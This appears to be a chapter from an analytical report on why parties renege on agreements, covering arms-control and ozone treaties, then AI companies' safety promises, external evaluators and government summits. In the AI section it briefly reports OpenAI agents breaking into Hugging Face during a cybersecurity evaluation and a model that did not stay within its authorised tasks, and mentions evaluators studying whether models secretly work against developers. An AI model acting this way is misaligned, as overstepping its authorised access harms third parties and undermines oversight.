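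The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers that year, and many said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. In 2019 scientists using measurements from South Korea and Japan traced 40 to 60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. China's government, which had accepted money from the fund to close its CFC industry, disputed the scale of the problem but raided factories, destroyed equipment and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

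Supporters of the managerial view can point out that other governments responded to China with evidence and publicity rather than sanctions. They can also argue that Beijing lacked the capacity to police thousands of small workshops. The treaty survived a serious breach, as Chayes and Chayes would expect.

The detection lag was more than five years, however, far too long for the 40% cut in the example above. Other countries did not resume production in the meantime, partly because their industries had moved to substitutes and had little to gain from going back, so for them the limit was no longer deep. The foam makers could still profit from breaking a clear rule, and their own government stopped them by punishing them.

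## Where the explanations disagree, and what the evidence shows

Most withdrawals fit more than one explanation, so a single negotiation is rarely enough to choose between them. The table labels the five explanations, in the order used so far, "rival's promise", "secrets", "home approval", "changed votes" and "no intent", and the opposing view "help and rules". The last two columns are judgements. The table includes the ozone and chemical weapons treaties, which governments completed, for comparison.

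| Negotiation | What governments accepted | Where withdrawal came | Fits best | Fits worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control, 1946 | The goal of a ban and a finding that control was feasible | Before an agreed draft | Rival's promise | Home approval |
| Test ban, 1958–63 | A network of control posts | Talks on the number and rules of inspections | Secrets | Changed votes |
| Biological weapons protocol, 1995–2001 | The draft as a basis for decision (most states, but not the United States) | Before adoption | Secrets | Help and rules |
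| Complete nuclear test ban, 1996 | Signature | Ratification | Home approval (United States); rival's promise (Russia) | No intent |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Signature | Before any ratification vote in the Senate | Home approval | Secrets |
| Shipping emissions, 2025 | The draft | The adoption session | Changed votes | Secrets |
| Autonomous weapons, 2014–26 | Principles and a report | The mandate to negotiate | No intent | Home approval |
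| Ozone, 1985–92 | A framework, then cuts | None before the cuts took effect | Help and rules | No intent |
| Chemical weapons, 1992–97 | A complete text | None, after a near miss in the US Senate | Secrets, which the rules protected | Rival's promise |

Most of these talks are well known because they failed, and several are standard illustrations of the theory that fits them best. This makes it easy to overestimate how much a particular cause matters. Suppose that 20 of 100 negotiations fail, and that 10 of those 20 involved a dispute over secrets. A researcher who studied only the failures might blame secrecy for half of them, but its importance depends on how many of the successes involved the same kind of dispute. If 40 of the 80 successes did, talks failed 20% of the time with or without a dispute. If only 10 did, talks failed 50% of the time with a dispute and 12.5% without one, which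 would suggest that secrecy matters.

Adding two successes doesn't solve the problem, because they are also famous cases. But the explanations lead to different predictions about verification, penalties and warning signs, and some of the evidence on these comes from studies that did not select cases for failure.

### Would better verification have saved the deals?

Faster detection should save a deal blocked by fear of cheating, and inspections that reveal less should save one blocked by worries about exposing secrets. Neither should help much where a legislature objects to the cost, an opponent of the deal has threatened wavering states, or a government never wanted the limit.

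The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest thing to a controlled comparison for the failed biological weapons protocol. Many of the same states negotiated both in the 1990s, and both involved sending inspectors into commercial plants full of trade secrets. The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Negotiators finished the text in 1992, 130 states signed it in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. Its inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants. Any party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country. The host can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the convention's executive council can stop the inspection.

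#### How the convention protects secrets

The United States had proposed challenge inspections "anytime, anywhere" in 1984 but backed away from this in 1991, much as it did in the missile talks. The solution was managed access, set out in Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit chemical analysis to the substances the treaty lists, and let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

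Governments tried out inspections before they agreed on the rules. From the late 1980s more than a dozen countries held trial inspections, mostly at chemical plants, and Britain practised challenge inspections at its own military sites. The American chemical industry helped shape the rules and then lobbied for the treaty. It had a commercial reason, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, estimated that its members could lose $600 million a year in sales if the United States didn't join.

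The Chemical Weapons Convention nearly failed in the US Senate. The Clinton administration called off a vote in September 1996 because it expected to lose. By the following spring, enough other states had ratified the treaty for it to take effect on 29 April 1997 even without the United States. If the United States stayed out, it would have no seat on the executive council. On 24 April the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, with 28 conditions, including a ban on sending samples taken in the United States abroad for analysis. The vote fits Fearon's finding about outside deadlines well. It also fits Putnam's account of ratification, since the administration won over doubtful senators by accepting conditions it could meet without reopening the treaty.

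#### Why the same approach did not work for biology

The draft biological weapons protocol also let hosts control access, and trial visits had suggested that this could work. If managed access were enough to make inspections acceptable, the United States should have been able to accept both treaties.

One difference is technical. Covering equipment reduces both what inspectors can steal and what they can find. In the inequality used earlier for inspected limits, s is the value of the secrets exposed for each unit added to the chance of discovery, so covers help only if they cut exposure by a larger proportion than they cut detection. Suppose an uncovered visit adds 30 percentage points to the chance of discovery and exposes secrets worth 12, so that s is 40. At a chemical plant, covers might cut exposure to 4.5 but detection only to 27 points, because inspectors can still test for listed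 poisons. Then s falls to about 17, and the highest safe level of inspection rises from 20% to 48%. At a biological plant, the culture in the tank may be both the trade secret and the evidence. If covers cut exposure to 6 and detection to 15 points, s is still 40 and the highest safe level stays at 20%.

The two agreements also differed politically. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile in 1985, so the United States was already doing most of what the chemical convention required. Downs and colleagues would call that a shallow commitment for the United States, though it was a deep one for a state that wanted to keep its weapons. Republican senators found the chemical convention easier to support because the elder President Bush had signed it, while a new administration inherited the protocol. A state that rejected the protocol lost no trade and remained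 in a convention that already banned germ weapons. We can't tell from two cases how much each difference mattered.

#### The convention's later record

International inspectors verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The United States and Russia were open about their delays, and other parties tolerated them, as the managerial view would predict.

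The convention did much worse with parties that hid weapons. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, handed over the stockpile it had declared, and used sarin again in 2017. The other parties did not suspend its voting rights until 2021. In 2018 a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although negotiators had spent years on the rules for one. Verification that governments will accept may therefore leave room for determined cheats. Most states joined anyway, which counts against the view that fear of cheating is what stops deals.

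Better verification probably made the chemical treaty possible. In the test-ban talks, more accurate seismology might have reduced the number of inspections needed, though it might not have won the votes in Congress. Better verification would not have helped the shipping framework, where opponents objected to the charge, or Kyoto. For the biological protocol, researchers could measure the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting trade secrets. They could hide a mock violation at a working plant, vary how much the host may cover, and record what inspectors find and which trade secrets they learn. American records of the 2001 policy review would show whether officials ever identified a set of visits they could accept.

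### Do penalties hold parties in or keep them out?

In the commitment view, penalties should make a limit more attractive because they bind rivals. Downs and colleagues add that governments unsure they will comply should stay out if breaches have serious consequences. Chayes and Chayes expect formal penalties to matter little either way.

Real treaties are poor evidence on this because governments choose the penalties with their own prospects in mind. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015) avoided this problem in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation* by running an experiment on 95 American policy elites, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators, business executives and campaigners. The participants had an average of 22 years' experience.

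Each participant read about a trade agreement that would benefit its members more if others also joined and complied. Half, chosen at random, read that an independent body would "promptly and credibly" punish violators by taking away some of the agreement's benefits. The other half read that the agreement had no formal means of punishment. Participants rated their chance of signing on a five-step scale, in steps of 20 percentage points. They rated it again after learning that their country had a 50% chance of being unable to comply and that failure could damage its credibility.

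| Stated chance of signing | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5% | 13% |
| 21–40% | 3% | 23% |
| 41–60% | 27% | 26% |
| 61–80% | 47% | 28% |
| 81–100% | 17% | 9% |

The average fell by 0.74 of a step, or about 15 percentage points. It fell 3 points more with formal enforcement than without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that these elites dislike making promises their country may break, whether or not the treaty punishes them. They also report that, before the warning, enforcement made participants more willing to join.

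The sample was too small to rule out a deterrent effect. In the simplest regression, the 95% confidence interval for enforcement runs from roughly 12 points more reluctance to 5 points less. The 15-point fall is also hard to interpret, because every participant received the warning before answering the second question, leaving no comparison group. The warning combined the risk of default with a reminder about credibility, so some of the fall may reflect the reminder, or participants' sense of what the researchers expected to hear.

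#### Patience can keep a government out

To measure patience, the study also had participants make 20 choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days. After the warning, willingness to sign fell by about 11 points more among the most patient participants than among the least patient. This result makes sense, although patience was not randomly assigned.

The prisoner's dilemma used earlier (5 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race) can illustrate it if we add the option of staying out for a payoff of 2 per quarter. Suppose a government expects to comply for four quarters and default in the fifth, after which everyone races. With a discount factor of 0.8, joining is worth 12.5 and staying out is worth 10, so the government joins. With a factor of 0.95, which gives future payoffs more weight, joining is worth 30.7 and staying out is worth 40, so it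 stays out. Giving the future more weight makes a government keener to keep promises and, for the same reason, warier of making them. Some governments that step back before a binding vote may be behaving like the patient participants.

#### Enforcement in treaties already in force

Steven Hoffman and colleagues studied what treaties achieve after governments join. Over ten years, as Hoffman recounts on Democracy Without Borders, they searched 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Their 2022 meta-analysis combined the results of the 82 better studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties in other fields mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature within negotiators' control that showed potential to make treaties in those other fields work better. Poirier and Hoffman therefore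 recommend enforcement to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

The synthesis partly supports both sides. Enforcement was the only promising design choice, as Downs and colleagues would expect. But the treaties that worked did so through shared norms and socialisation rather than slow legal processes, which is closer to Chayes and Chayes's view. The enforcement finding should also be treated with caution, because the states that agree to penalties may be those that already intend to comply.

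The experiment and the synthesis suggest that penalties for breaking a treaty are better at keeping members in than at deterring doubtful states from joining. But both draw heavily on trade, where retaliation is easy and rarely dangerous. A stronger test would repeat the experiment with a weapons limit, randomly vary the risk of default, and include officials from several countries.

Penalties can also fall on states that stay out of an agreement, as with the trade restrictions in the ozone and chemical treaties, or on states that join one, as with the American threats over shipping. These penalties change what a government gains or loses from the vote itself, which may be why they appear so often in accounts of how governments decided. A penalty for breaking an agreement affects that decision only if the government thinks it might one day break it.

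### Can outsiders see a withdrawal coming?

Each explanation implies its own warning sign: a coming shift in power, sensitive sites on the inspection list, an election or a thin majority in the legislature, dependence on an opponent, refusal to accept any early burden, or a weak administration. Nobody has tested all of these on a full set of negotiations. Researchers have better data on governments that leave organisations or are slow to ratify agreements.

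#### Exits from international organisations

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 488 exits since 1914, across 198 countries and 534 organisations. Of these, 387 were withdrawals, and in the rest the organisation suspended the member. Withdrawals averaged three or four a year and have not become more common.

Having policy preferences far from those of the other members made a state more likely to withdraw, and so did declining power. A government that expects to be weaker later has reason to force a decision now, while a rising state can wait. Populism, nationalism and tough enforcement showed no systematic link to withdrawal, though other researchers dispute this for nationalism and for organisations with more authority.

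von Borzyskowski and Vabulas interpret withdrawal mainly as a way to bargain. About 90% of threats to leave come to nothing, and about half of the states that do leave come back. In 2018, for instance, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower postal costs, and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. This resembles Fearon's model of states holding out for better terms, and it means that a threat to leave is weak evidence that a state will go. Leaving is costly as well. In the book behind these figures, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, report that states which leave are more likely to have their political risk ratings downgraded, and less likely to win later treaty partners or temporary seats on the UN Security Council.

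Individual exits are hard to forecast even when the predictors are known. Weyrauch (2021), in *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, notes that an earlier analysis by the same two researchers used between 150,000 and 420,000 observations, each covering one country's membership of one organisation in one year. It recorded about 200 withdrawals. At the upper figure, that is about one withdrawal for every 2,100 years of membership. If being an outlier multiplied a country's risk of withdrawing by ten, that country would still have a more than 99% chance of remaining a member in any given year.

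Weyrauch suggests that domestic politics determines which dissatisfied governments leave, but the theory supports opposite predictions about coalition governments. They might leave more readily because their parties can share the blame, or less readily because any one party may block the decision. Exits are far more common if one includes treaties of all kinds. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, whom Weyrauch cites, counted 1,574 between 1945 and 2004.

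#### Slow ratification

Delayed ratification of a treaty is closer in time to reneging than exit is. In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2013) studied 2,595 bilateral investment treaties signed between 1959 and 2007. In these treaties, two countries promise to protect each other's investors. They tested whether the time from signature to ratification depended on how far domestic institutions constrain the executive, how well a government can foresee trouble at home, and the relationship between the two countries. The results generally supported all three influences.

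The findings on domestic constraints and foresight match Putnam's account of involuntary defection. Haftel and Thompson's *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification* reports that governments signed investment treaties faster after the Cold War but took longer to ratify them, and that about 600 remained unratified. How easily governments sign a treaty is therefore a poor guide to whether they will ratify it.

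#### How far these results apply to reneging

Backing out before a binding vote differs from both exit and delay. States usually have to announce months in advance that they are leaving an organisation. Delaying an investment treaty affects only one partner, and the state responsible may simply be busy. A delegation that goes quiet between rounds, or abstains after voting yes, gives no notice and appears in neither dataset.

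States can also renege much more often at that earlier stage. Of the 63 states that approved the shipping draft in April 2025, at least 14 (22%) did not vote to continue six months later, in October. This case is famous for going wrong, so its rate shouldn't be treated as typical, but it is hundreds of times the yearly rate at which states leave organisations.

The two predictors of exit only partly fit these cases. The Soviet Union in 1946 and the United States in 2001 were both outliers among the negotiating states, but neither was declining. In the shipping talks, China, India, Kenya and Panama had voted with the majority in April, so distance from the other members would not have identified them. Dependence on an opponent might have identified some of them, though it fits China poorly.

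A proper test would follow a large number of negotiations from the first mandate onwards, including the uneventful and successful ones, and record every delegation's position at each round. Researchers would publish their forecasts before each vote and state which warning sign each forecast relies on. The shipping talks offer an early chance to try this. Delegates adjourned for one year in October 2025, then in December 2026 postponed adoption again, to October 2027. Two rounds of positions are already on record, and governments have not yet settled what shipowners would pay.

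## AI companies: promised tests and pauses, and what became of them

Since July 2023 the leading AI companies have accepted four shared sets of safety promises, and several have also written their own policies. Most of these include a promise of some form of testing, and a few include a promise to stop work if the results are bad. Companies have since narrowed some promises, but in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, held back training or releases to their own disadvantage.

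### Why a company promises and then narrows

A safety promise earns a company goodwill at once, but the company gives up little until a test delays a product. How much it then loses depends on its competitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has promised four weeks of outside testing before each release. It loses 10 units for each week of delay when it is well ahead, and 30 when a rival is about to release a similar model. It would lose 80 units through damaged trust if it openly broke the promise, and 50 if it rewrote the promise beforehand. When it is well ahead, it loses 40 units by testing, so it runs the tests. In a close race it would lose 120, so it rewrites the promise, even if its view of the danger hasn't changed.

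Companies say they revise their promises because of competition, because they have learned more about the risks, and because some test results are too sensitive to publish. They don't usually admit to promising tests to avoid legislation, or to choosing vague language so that they could back out later. Outsiders have to infer those motives from the timing and wording of the promises.

### Four sets of promises

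In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden administration "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". Independent experts would do part of the testing, but the text did not specify how long they would have, what they could examine, or what would happen if a model did badly. The promises were to last until a law covered much the same issues. Eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced in July 2024 that Apple had joined too.

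OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent evaluations before release since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final release candidates. But one of those testers, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, complained that it had been given little time with o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. Both accounts can be true because the 2023 promise set no minimum testing time.

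Testing just before release can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and gains from wider access, but a promise to test "before release" doesn't cover harm a model does during development.

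At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted stronger wording. Each agreed to define a level of risk it considered intolerable and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. However, each company chose its own level and could change it later. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft framework by the deadline and finished it in August 2025.

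The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, and one way for them to demonstrate compliance is to follow a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta refused to sign, objecting to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Act still bound Meta, which had turned down only a method of showing compliance. The safety chapter asks for outside evaluation of the most capable models but allows exceptions, for example if a company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

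The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers:

- internal controls on what models can do, during training as well as deployment;
- an internal team to check those controls;
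- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers mentions a pause or the publication of results. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but for now the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet and work out standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

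The accord covers more of a model's life than the 2023 promise did, because its controls apply during training. But the outsiders have the narrower task of checking whether a company's controls achieve the goals the company set for them.

### How researchers have scored the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments of 2023 into specific criteria and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

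This method measures what companies disclose as much as what they do. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, even though there are good security reasons to publish little. A company can also earn credit for outside testing even if the testers had too little time. The companies that joined later also had less time to act.

Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after Seoul. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would still score only 52%. Almost none of the companies specified what capabilities would make them pause development, which was the core of the Seoul promise. The study scored documents, so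 a company could score well without following its own framework. The standard is also severe, since industries such as aviation had decades to develop their risk management.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, had a panel of experts grade seven companies in July 2025 on 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI each got a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. The panel drew on public documents and companies' survey answers, so it had to take some claims on trust. A different panel might also have weighed the areas differently.

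None of these three exercises can show whether a company would keep a promise once doing so went against its interests, because the scorers saw only what companies wrote or chose to report.

### Two policies that companies rewrote

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" these requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

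A reasonable argument for this clause is that one company's restraint prevents less harm if a dangerous capability is already on sale elsewhere. But the clause lets the least careful company influence other companies' minimum safeguards. Suppose three companies' safeguards rate 9, 8 and 5 on some scale, and the first two have such a clause. When the third releases a dangerous system, the first two can argue for dropping to 6 and still claim to be more careful than the third. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it is met.

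In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised regular reports on risk and a public roadmap of safety goals.

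Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said that measuring dangerous capabilities had turned out to be less clear-cut than it had hoped, so there could be models that nobody could say had or had not crossed a threshold.

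Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, found the change understandable but worrying. He told Time that without fixed lines, danger could build up gradually and no single moment would force a decision. Another objection is that the new policy no longer requires a pause in a close race, when companies are tempted to cut corners and a pause matters most. Anthropic can answer that its old pledge would probably have failed in the same conditions, and that an honest policy is better than one it would abandon under pressure.

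The replacement goals have a short but partly encouraging record. One was for Anthropic to build an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, judged the result and may modify any goal it finds too hard, so meeting one is stronger evidence that the company made an effort than that the goals constrain it.

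### The costly steps of 2026

Both companies delayed their own products in 2026, which would not be expected of a company that treated its promises only as publicity. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the development and release of new models over concerns about security and about whether the models would behave as intended. According to Axios, this included a two-week halt to some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later said it made this decision "at a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks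 during internal tests.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts the delay at six weeks or more. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic used the time to move staff into security work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. But smaller-scale research continued, which makes up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

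Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, so that each model doesn't immediately speed up work on its successor. In the same essay, Anthropic's chief executive recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. The gap is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic fears being the only company to wait.

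The example at the start of this section suggests that companies in a close race will rewrite their promises rather than stop work. OpenAI likely paused in part because continuing had also become riskier. Its own agents had broken into another company, and a second such attack could have harmed it far more than losing a few weeks of training. New information about risk can therefore lead a company to widen a promise as well as narrow it. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint if Amodei's account is right. It was also a smaller sacrifice, since the company had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market earlier that month and could afford to wait.

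### Letting evaluators in

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge that day. A few days later he wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). The two pledges were more specific than anything in the accord that followed, so it is easier to check whether they were kept.

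#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what they cover.

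The terms seem to have improved through bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and a source said that Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing part of a risk report and needs approval before publishing.

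METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI itself. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged the company's public risk report in August to have understated the acceleration.

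Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Drug companies objected to germ-weapons inspectors for a similar reason. The problem is hard to avoid because the data that prove an acceleration also reveal how to achieve it. A government inspector bound to secrecy could use evidence that a public report would have to leave out.

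The review still added something to what the public knew. A second METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but called it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic also changed what it told investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two versions of its stock-market filing. The first warned that the company "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace of progress. The second, filed on 10 November, said that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on its current models. Whether METR's findings prompted the change is unknown. Securities law may have mattered too,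 because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

#### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI's arrangements caused conflict before they began. In October it fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them believed they were really fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Evaluators depend on staff being willing to talk to them, and one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties.

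On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

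Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but said the agreements fall short of employee-level access. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord specifies only "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so the agreements plausibly satisfy it. A company that has made two promises on the same subject can keep the weaker one and truthfully say it kept its word. However, OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and a second phase with wider access would address the criticism.

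| Promise | Carried out by early December 2026 | Still missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators (12 September) | Six METR staff inside the company since October | Full access for other evaluators |
| OpenAI: the same (12 September) | Agreements with four evaluators, limited to agreed topics | Employee-level access |
| White House accord: an outside evaluator (29 September) | Anthropic and OpenAI have appointed theirs | A common auditor, method or standard |
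| Anthropic: 14-day wait (30 November) | Announced | A record of keeping it, and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends |
| Anthropic: delayed pre-training (30 November) | Start moved to January | Whether security progress satisfies the company by then |

In all these arrangements, the companies choose who examines them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm.

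### Would a law change the incentive?

In the invented example, the promise failed because it did not bind rivals. If a law required every company to test for the same four weeks, a week's delay would no longer let a rival get ahead. The cost of the tests would fall back to about 40, and the company would have no reason to avoid them. A company that wants to be careful should therefore want a law, just as DuPont preferred a worldwide limit on CFCs to one that bound only American firms.

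Both companies now make this argument. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and control of the overall pace of development. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess risks before each training run and before release, and a regulator could block a model that proved too dangerous. Amodei holds that only a law can make compliance widespread. In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI called for shared standards so that careful developers do not fall behind, and for limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's.

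It is easy to support a law in principle when it is unlikely to pass, and Washington had just chosen a voluntary accord. Companies' responses to an actual bill are better evidence. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire independent auditors every year. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

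California's next attempt, SB 53, dropped the annual audit and took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing their models. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes materially false claims about following it, risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. For a company that earns billions, the fine is small compared with the cost of a month's delay in a close race, so publicity and the threat of stricter law are probably stronger deterrents.

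California's SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to break a promise secretly but does little to stop it from rewriting one. A developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic also keeps a separate framework for complying with the law, so it can cut back its voluntary policy without changing the document that the state can enforce.

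## Governments and AI: what has been agreed and declined since 2023

California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but it can't bind that developer's rivals abroad. Only an agreement between governments could do that. Since 2023, governments have discussed AI safety at a series of summits, at the United Nations, and in direct talks between Washington and Beijing. They have endorsed many texts, but as of early December 2026 there was no record of a vote on a binding international limit on frontier AI.

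### The AI summits

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to keep cooperating on research into the risks, but the declaration did not require them to impose any restrictions.

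The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to a limit. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them, and hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit. China took part but did not sign. The companies also promised at the Seoul summit not to develop or deploy models above their own risk thresholds.

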